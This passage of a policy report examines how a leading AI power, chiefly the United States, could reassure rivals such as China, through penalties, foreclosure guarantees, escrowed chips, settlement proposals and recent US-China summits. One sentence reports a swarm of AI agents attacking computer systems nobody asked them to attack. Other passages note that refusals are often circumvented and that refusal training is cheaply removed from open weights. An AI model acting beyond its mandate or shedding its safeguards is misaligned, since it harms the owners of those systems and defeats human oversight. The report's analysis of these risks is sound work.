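Reputational damage alone is unlikely to be a penalty of that size. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage may not need those dealings. Patell and Guest think a damaged reputation would still hurt the United States somewhat, because ruling by force would be less attractive than leading a prosperous world that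 accepted American leadership, but they do not expect this to be enough of a penalty on its own.

Reducible costs, such as a deposit the leader gets back if it keeps its word, are more promising because they put something material at stake and do not rely on anyone's disapproval. The same condition applies, so the deposit must be worth at least as much to the leader as what it would gain by trampling its rival. The power shift problem therefore remains, and no government has experience with deposits on that scale.

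The appendices treat a change of intentions separately. If a restrained leader has a probability p of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage, the rival holds back only if

p ≤ c/V_B

With the same numbers, the limit is 5/20, or 25%. Patell and Guest apply this formula to a pledge whose penalty is large enough to stop an aggressive leader. Such a pledge should survive a change of government because the new leaders would face the same penalty. The formula matters if the penalty was too small from the start, or if later leaders value domination more than the designers expected.

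### Removing the option to attack

If no penalty the leading power could bear is large enough, it could try to make trampling its rivals impossible. Patell and Guest call such a step a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or systems that can do these things but refuse to, even when the government orders them to. A rival that was certain of either guarantee would no longer need to judge American intentions.

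Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and users have often found ways around refusals. Leaving out a dangerous ability is also difficult, because the ability may emerge as a system becomes generally more capable.

Proving the guarantee to a rival would be harder still. The rival would need to know that every American system it knew of was safe, and that no others existed. Checking the known systems could expose secrets that would help it catch up. One inspection would not be enough, because anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. To rule out hidden systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States.

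Even a perfectly verified AI system could do harmless-looking research that led to a new weapon, which the United States could then use without further help from the AI. A guarantee strict enough to prevent this might also block valuable work in medicine, materials or energy.

AI systems also increasingly help to build their successors, so a guarantee covering only the current generation might soon be worthless. In principle, each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. But developers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and this scheme would make some of its goals permanent. Whoever controlled the method could also use it to make bad principles permanent. This arrangement would reassure a rival most, but it could make AI more dangerous for everyone, including that rival.

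### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest recommend combining several weaker measures. Diplomacy would come first, although a government can easily give private assurances it does not mean. Regular meetings would let a rival see whether American aims were changing, and let Washington see whether the rival believed its assurances. The two governments could also use the meetings to negotiate stronger commitments.

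AI companies publish model specifications, which describe how their systems should behave. These documents could require the systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, a principle the United States has already accepted in the UN Charter. The government could apply the same rule to its own systems, audit any exceptions, restrict access to models without the rule, and change the rule only through a public process. An administration could still get around these safeguards, but it would have to involve more people and would more likely be caught. The companies need to take part because rivals may not distinguish them from the state. One study that Patell and Guest cite found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power.

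Chips could in theory have built-in limits that stop them from running systems with certain dangerous abilities. The technology may need several more years of development, and it would not solve the problem of harmless-looking research.

The institutional proposals deal with who can order an attack. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. At least for weapons developed with AI, the Defense Department could stop using a rule that lets it hide the most secret weapons programmes from all but a few members of Congress and their staff. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike.

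The cases of Libya and Iran show how much Congress would have to change. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits military action without congressional approval. In 2025 the Trump administration said it did not need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. A 2014 bill to strengthen consultation covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. The law on covert action also has exceptions that could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely, so Patell and Guest suggest setting fixed deadlines and informing more committees.

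These reforms would help most against a sudden change of intentions, because a new president would need more people's cooperation to use the advantage. They would help less if Congress itself wanted to use it. Some could also alarm the rival, which might take a new rule for AI-designed weapons as a sign that the United States expected to have them soon.

### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

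Three more speculative mechanisms would bind the United States more tightly, but Patell and Guest do not expect it to accept the resulting loss of sovereignty today.

The first method is escrow, in which a third party holds American assets and returns them only if the United States keeps its promise. Money would be a poor deposit, because the United States could wait until it got the money back and then attack. AI chips might be better. The United States could house many of them in another country and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them.

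The country hosting the chips would have to be strong enough to resist American pressure, yet trustworthy enough that the United States did not fear losing the chips for no reason. Few countries would satisfy both the United States and China. The deposit would also have to grow with the American economy, and the United States might use its new weapons to take the chips back by force.

Active shields are weapons that physically cannot carry out a first strike. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, and an interceptor could work only after an attack had begun. States already put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised launches, but these restrain individual officers, not the government. Shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal and inspectors could confirm that nobody had removed the limits. Each side would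 also try to fool the sensors. The United States might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, while its rival might hide a real one to keep them locked. A rule based on location is easier to protect because the weapon has to detect only its own position, not who started the war.

Automatic degradation would damage or lock important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike. For instance, a switch might cut the power to military data centres. The designers would have to prevent a rival from triggering the switch with false evidence. The United States might also build new systems that the switch did not control.

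Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the "snapback" clause attached to Iran's 2015 agreement. If one participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions on Iran would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, and it worked as designed. But it could punish only Iran. When the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran had no comparable way to impose an automatic penalty on it. A mechanism to restrain a leading AI power would have to penalise the stronger side.

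### Making peace more attractive

All these measures aim to reduce a rival's fears. The inducements Karl Mueller recommends in the collection by Kreps and colleagues would also give the rival more to lose by attacking. They include joint AI development, technology exchanges between American and Chinese firms, and more openness about American plans. Even a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing if it expected America's allies to be a moderating influence.

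Mueller offers three cautions. A reputation changes slowly, and people who already distrust a government notice whatever confirms their view, so a country racing hard to win will struggle to seem harmless. A country that makes itself vulnerable reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do that country enough damage. Promised rewards can also lose credibility, so they work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well.

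The sanctions relief in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal was ongoing and conditional, but an American president could end it alone, with little immediate harm to the United States. A reward is safer for the recipient if the giver would also lose by stopping it. For example, if American and Chinese companies depended on the same project, both sides would lose if it ended.

Mueller also points out that some of these aims conflict. The United States cannot fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure China, and sharing technology may calm a rival but also strengthen it. He therefore favours steps with fewer side effects, such as spreading out infrastructure, getting better at identifying attackers, and not exaggerating what AGI will do for the American military. He expects reassurance to work better with other countries than with China in the near term.

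In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He is responding to "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which each country would sabotage any rival that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. Mazarr argues that neither side could destroy hundreds of targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, that neither would know when to strike, and that constant threats of sabotage would make both governments increasingly suspicious of each other. He thinks nuclear deterrence was more stable because each side knew it could retaliate after an attack and so had less need to strike first.

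His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, combines the pledges with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, stronger protection against attacks and accidents. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities. This restraint is essential because a promise not to attack AI programmes mostly benefits the country that is ahead. Without that restraint, the trailing rival would give up a way to stop the leader and get nothing in return.

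Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country can dominate. Gradual progress would make his pledges much easier to keep because, as Powell's model shows, a slow shift in power lets two states adjust their bargain as they go. A sudden leap would put the pledges under the most strain while leaving the rival the least time to decide whether to trust them.

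### Whether restraint gives too much away

Patell and Guest argue that the United States would benefit most from limiting itself, even though its adversaries would benefit too. A preventive war with China would do the United States enormous harm even if it won. Restraint makes sense if avoiding the risk of that war matters more than keeping the ability to destroy China as a state. During the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

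This is persuasive as long as the promise covers only a rival's survival, but the rival may define survival broadly. Beijing could argue that American support for Taiwan, or for critics of the Communist Party, threatened the Chinese state. Patell and Guest acknowledge that tools for making binding commitments might help adversaries extract unreasonable ones. The United States would therefore need to specify which actions it was ruling out, such as invasion, a disarming strike or the overthrow of the government, and which it was not. The wording would matter, as it did in 1994, when Ukraine accepted security "assurances", a vaguer term than "guarantees".

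The promise also doesn't need to be completely believable. Before attacking, a rival would have to think that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States would get it, and that the United States would then use it to trample the rival. Suppose Chinese leaders put the first two chances at 80% each and the third at 60%. The combined risk is about 38%, which is above the 25% limit in the earlier example, so they would attack. If American measures led them to lower the third chance to 35%, the combined risk would fall to about 22%, and they would hold back although they still had serious doubts. The reassurance would only have to last until the balance changed, for instance because China had caught up.

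The limit is lower for responses by which China would lose less, such as sabotage. If China lost 1 instead of 5 by launching a cyberattack that was sure to stop the American programme, the limit would fall from 25% to 5%. Partial reassurance might therefore prevent a war without stopping sabotage.

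## Settlements proposed for the period after an AI lead

Several writers have suggested terms that a leading AI power could offer its rivals. Some want the United States to win first and then make an offer, while others want a deal before anyone knows who will win. The proposals also differ on what the rival would give up and receive, who would enforce the terms, and why either side would keep to them.

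### Offers from strength

Aschenbrenner would wait the longest to offer a deal. In *Situational Awareness*, he proposes that the United States make the offer to China and other adversaries once it is clear that the United States will win the race to superintelligence. They would accept safety rules and limits on dangerous AI. In return, the United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects them to agree because they would know they could no longer win. American military power would back the deal, as he says it backed the nuclear nonproliferation regime.

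Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty made before one country has a lead in AI would be unstable because cheating would be too tempting. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. If they had abolished nuclear weapons, the first country to rebuild a few could have threatened everyone. He argues that an AI treaty would be as fragile as abolition if a lead of a few months could be decisive.

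This is a good argument against relying on trust alone, but waiting is also dangerous, because Aschenbrenner himself expects enormous incentives for first strikes before either side has won. An offer made after the race would come too late to prevent such strikes, unless Washington had told Beijing the terms in advance. The two governments might also disagree about whether the race was over. Aschenbrenner would like a lead of about two years, but China has usually trailed by much less and might not accept that it had lost.

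The nuclear comparison also fits China poorly. Aschenbrenner's deal would put China in the position of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons, not that of the Soviet Union. China's only protection would be a promise from a state it could no longer punish.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a more gradual approach in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, expand its AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Its remaining adversaries would grow isolated, until accepting the same bargain served them better than competing.

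Such an offer would reach third countries long before it reached China. China could see the coalition as a hostile bloc, as the Soviet Union saw the Marshall Plan. Amodei also wanted the coalition to promote democracy, which Beijing would probably see as a threat to Communist Party rule. If China believed Aschenbrenner's guarantee of noninterference, it would find that easier to accept.

By 2026 Amodei was more worried about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, he argued that AI companies should slow down because AI was speeding up its own development. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments if their compliance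 could be checked.

Amodei still wants the United States to keep its chip controls. In November, he called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). But in December he said he would support a pause that included a verifiable freeze in China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). The two statements are compatible if he thinks such a freeze is unlikely.

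Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Shared safety rules would make both countries safer, but China could accept them and still fall further behind if the chip controls continued. China would therefore also want to know how the United States would treat it afterwards.

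*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Its members would regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. O'Keefe says the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, which would let them exclude countries that refused the rules.

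An international organisation would set standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, and members would review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and AI software.

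Expulsion from the club would be a serious penalty for a country without its own AI industry. It would be a weaker threat to China, because China already cannot freely buy the best American chips. The club would have to supply China before it had anything to take away. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join, and suggests that the club might at first resemble COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. That resemblance would make the club look more like containment than an invitation.

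O'Keefe also admits that the scheme works best if private companies do most of the development and their governments regulate them in good faith. The United States and its rivals might all be much more lenient with their own military AI, so a club that inspected only private laboratories would miss the systems that a rival feared most.

### What the leader could share

Most of these offers include benefit sharing, which means giving other countries access to AI resources or services, or a share of the profits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI report, compares these three forms. The forms differ in how easily a rival could turn them to military use and in whether the leading power could take them back.

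| What the leader shares | Possible military use | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, such as chips, data, training methods and skilled staff | Training military models | It can end cloud access, but cannot easily recover chips or knowledge |
| Access to finished AI systems | Help with cyberattacks or weapons research, if the safeguards fail | It can cut off an online service, but not a model that the rival has downloaded |
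| Profits, paid as cash or company shares | Money for weapons or for the rival's own AI | It can stop future payments |

Resources are the most dangerous to share with a rival because they help it build systems that the leader does not control. In their summary of the GovAI report, Clare, Manning and Dennis also link resource sharing to the spread of powerful technology with both civilian and military uses. The danger also depends on how the resources are shared. Some cloud services give customers direct use of the hardware, which suits developers who want to design new kinds of models. Others provide ready-made tools for building applications, which would be less useful to a rival's military laboratories.

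O'Keefe warns that a country could accept shared chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep both. Providing only online access would prevent this, but it would leave the recipient dependent on the provider. Dennis and colleagues point out that a leading state could withdraw benefits after other countries had come to rely on them, or forbid those countries to develop competing models. The leading power might want such a ban in a settlement with its main rival.

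The GovAI report mainly discusses poorer countries, but it suggests that if the United States became extremely dominant, it could share some benefits with competitors, under restrictions, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would be preserved. Even ordinary access to American chatbots would be a change for China, where none of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude was officially available in January 2025.

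Rivals already share some information because doing so protects both sides. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on the positions of satellites to prevent collisions. For the same reason, the leading power could share AI that detects new epidemics. Helping rivals with cyber defence would be harder, since a tool that finds flaws in a country's own software may also find them in its enemy's. These are sensible first steps, but they are far from enough to persuade China to give up its own frontier AI. In return for that, China would probably want a say in how the leading power develops and uses its most advanced systems.

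### Deals before anyone has won

The AI Futures Project, which earlier published the forecast *AI 2027*, wrote the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 so that AI safety research can catch up.

Both governments would send all advanced chips to data centres that each could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that controlling new chips would be easy because only a few companies design them and a few factories can make them. Finding existing chips would be slightly harder. AI research would also be public, so that outsiders could spot dangerous work.

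Under the plan's "mutually assured compute destruction", each side would put data centres where the other could destroy them, to discourage either from leaving the agreement. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman notes that Chinese data centres would go to Canada and American ones to Mongolia, and complains that the plan treats both hosts as convenient land instead of countries with their own interests.

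Plan A addresses part of Aschenbrenner's objection, because a country that broke the agreement could lose the chips it needed to race ahead. Unlike Aschenbrenner's own deal, it would also restrain the stronger side. But critics have found several gaps in the plan.

**Settling disputes.** *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan explains how each country could wreck the other's computing but not how they would settle smaller disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The critique argues that agreements normally provide a better way to settle disputes. The World Trade Organization, for example, has procedures meant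 to keep disputes from being decided purely by which side is stronger.

One of the scenario's writers replied that open research and case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present, and invited suggestions for a better system. They may be an improvement, but a president would still hesitate to expose the country's economy to a rival without knowing how disputes would be resolved. One possible rule would keep a disputed method banned until both governments approved it. Each government could then block the other's research for selfish reasons, although a plan meant to slow AI could tolerate some obstruction.

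**Exposed data centres.** Friedman argues that deliberately making data centres vulnerable could invite seizure, sabotage or a hasty attack during a false alarm. Striking first would not by itself prevent retaliation, because the victim could still reach the attacker's data centres. A more serious problem is that one country might depend on AI more than the other. The LessWrong critique describes a scenario in which China destroys both sides' computing because its economy could manage without it better than its rival's could. It also notes that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

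**Hidden progress.** One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expected researchers to find a training method so efficient that modest hardware would be enough for superintelligence. Plan A tries to slow research on such methods, but its rule that research must be public would also spread any breakthrough. Another commenter noted that keeping the method secret between the two governments would not solve the problem, because each could then run powerful systems without the other knowing.

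**Privacy.** Inspectors could see most of what the world's AI was doing. According to the critique, Plan A would allow the equivalent of only 100,000 H100 chips worldwide for consumer use with a firm promise not to store data, and 100 billion with no such promise. If most work and private life ran through AI, citizens and companies might object as strongly as armies would.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that the plan's creators recognise some of these risks, including that the first treaty could fall through and verification could be harder than expected.

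*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stricter terms. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and cap the computing power used to train a model until developers could build superintelligence without catastrophic risk. Inspectors would track AI chips to check compliance. Countries could keep using today's beneficial AI applications.

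A trailing rival would receive no new technology under this agreement, but the leader would have to stop too. The leader would give up more, so its main reason to join would be fear of losing control of superintelligence.

The LessWrong critique questions whether China would think it needed such a deal. It puts the American lead in models at about eight months, and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and many other fields. The Plan A writer replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement, because the side falling behind usually has the greater need for one. A deal may therefore be easiest to reach when each side thinks it could lose.

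### Why terms are easier to agree while the winner is unknown

A country unsure whether it will win has a reason to insure itself against losing. Suppose harsh terms would give the winner 95% of the benefits of superintelligence and the loser 5%, while mild terms would give them 70% and 30%. Suppose too that each additional gain matters less than the last, so that the value of a share is its square root.

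If each country has a 50% chance of winning, harsh terms have an expected value of 0.60 to each and mild terms 0.69, so both should prefer mild terms. Once a country is certain to win, harsh terms are worth 0.97 to it and mild terms only 0.84, so it no longer wants the insurance that mild terms provide against losing. With these numbers, a country prefers mild terms as long as its chance of winning is below about 70%.

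Governments would act on their own estimates, and both governments could be too optimistic. If American and Chinese leaders each believed they had an 80% chance of gaining the lead, at least one side would be wrong, but neither would accept the mild terms. American officials were similarly overconfident about their atomic monopoly in 1946. Sharing evidence of progress might correct such estimates, but governments have strong reasons to keep it secret.

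An early agreement also faces the commitment problem, since the winner would want to replace the mild terms with harsh ones. Aschenbrenner's deal avoids this problem because the winner chooses the terms after winning, but for the same reason the winner has little need to be generous. An early deal can produce fairer terms only if it creates a penalty that will still hurt the winner after it has won, such as an attack on the exposed data centres in Plan A. That threat would work only while the winner still needed the data centres and could not defend them.

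### Arrangements without a settlement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose mutual assured AI malfunction, in which threats of sabotage would deter any state from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. To keep these threats from leading to war, governments would explain in advance how they might escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let other states see some of what happens in those centres. The great powers would also track advanced chips to keep them from terrorists.

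Under deterrence by sabotage, a trailing rival would not have to trust the leader's promises, because it would keep its own means of stopping the leader. But neither side could easily tell when to strike, so the two governments would still need some of the negotiation that a treaty requires. They would have to agree on how much to reveal about their data centres and on what counted as an attempt at monopoly.

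Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium relies more on defence than on threats. Much of it requires little trust, since a country can improve its own defences without permission. But if the leader's AI suddenly became much better at attack than the rival's was at defence, resilience would no longer protect the rival.

The main proposals answer the five questions as follows:

| Proposal | When | Rival gives up | Rival gets | Who enforces it | Why keep to it |
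|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's deal | Once US victory is clear | Dangerous AI | Noninterference and peaceful benefits | The United States | The rival cannot win, but little binds the winner |
| Amodei's coalition (2024) | While the coalition's lead grows | Competition with the democracies | AI's benefits and relief from a stronger opponent | The coalition | Isolation is worse |
| Chips for Peace | Before or after a lead | Unregulated frontier AI | Services, computing or money | International inspectors and member states | Expulsion means losing chips and software |
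| Plan A | Before anyone wins | Secret research and a faster race | The same limits on the leader | Both countries | Each can destroy the other's data centres |
| The 2025 draft agreement | Before anyone wins | Large training runs and dangerous research | A halt by the leader and continued use of current AI | A US-Chinese coalition | Both fear the dangers of superintelligence |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Before anyone wins | An attempt at monopoly | The means to stop the leader's attempt | Each country | Each expects retaliation |

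### What the two governments have offered

American policy is closest to the offers from strength, but it lacks their promises to the loser. President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", which it linked to prosperity and national security. Dominance could mean selling the best products or having power over other states, and a rival planning for the worst would have to consider the second meaning.

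China presents its policy as a broader kind of sharing. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative made "shared benefits" a basic principle and promised AI services and infrastructure to poorer countries, according to Dennis and colleagues. In July 2026, China turned part of this programme into the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based.

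WAICO's founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that the organisation is independent of the United Nations, although António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says WAICO will follow the purposes of the UN Charter. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, but no country had formally announced it would join until the signing, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

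President Xi said that AI should not be one country's "solo performance", in a speech quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) gives China a way to offer AI to the countries that Amodei and O'Keefe wanted the democracies to win over. Some of these countries have reasons to consider China's offer, such as the chip licence requirements that Washington added in November for Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members of WAICO.

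Chinese commentary tends to treat American-led arrangements as a way to keep China down. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) contrasts an inclusive, open-source approach led by China with an American one built around export controls, and says that Beijing sees those controls as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony. Wei Shaojun has similarly warned Asian countries about depending on American chips. These views suit Beijing's interests, since WAICO gives China influence over poorer countries. But they suggest that China would be suspicious of an American offer of AI services unless it had some control over whether the services continued.

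Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that they agreed on a channel for AI safety, and that the White House said both would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes a more modest agreement to continue a dialogue and discuss a system for notifying each other of incidents. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump did not want to add to AI regulation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

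Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

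*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained. New American limits on remote access to chips took effect on the day the leaders met. Human control over weapons would reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it would not stop a government from deliberately using a decisive lead, because a human could still give the order.

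The dialogue could still become a place to prepare a larger agreement. IFP, an American policy organisation, recommends that Washington use it to write joint guidelines with China for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. This would commit neither country to a pause or to any terms for the loser. If the two governments later wanted a deal, they would already have worked out some of the inspections, so they could spend less time arguing about how to check compliance during a short period of uncertainty.
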